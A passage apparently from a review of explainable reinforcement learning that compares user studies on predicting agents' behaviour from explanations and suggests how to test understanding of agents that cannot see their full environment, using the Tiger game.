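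Tambwekar and Gombolay presented the same driving policy in four formats, so differences between groups came from the format, not the content. People predicted the car's behaviour in four clips, then did so again with an explanation. The main score gave more credit for confident correct answers and deducted more for confident wrong ones. Usability ratings favoured text. People with more computer science experience did relatively better with trees and programs than with text. Half of the participants began by watching the car crash. They liked the agent less than the other participants did but predicted its behaviour about as well. Everyone received an explanation the second time, so any improvement could have come from the explanation, practice or both.

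Of these four studies, only Alabdulkarim and colleagues' clearly used an agent that couldn't see the full state of its environment, because its field of view was limited. The agent's explanations described rewards and dangers, but not what it couldn't see. The taxi agent forecasts demand, so its uncertainty is about future outcomes, and the other two studies describe no hidden state. The experiments by Wang and colleagues, whose scouting robot could miss gunmen, are therefore more relevant to agents that lack information.

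The tests that Gyevnar and Towers recommend can be adapted for agents that cannot see the full state. In Tiger, a researcher could ask participants what the agent would do if the tiger moved to the other door but the sounds stayed the same. The agent would do the same thing, and a participant who expects it to switch doors has not understood that it acts on what it has heard. A test of whether people can correct the agent should include some games where its hearing is only 60% accurate. A participant who can predict that the agent will open a door after two matching sounds has understood its policy, but also needs to know that its hearing is less accurate in these games to realise that they should stop it.
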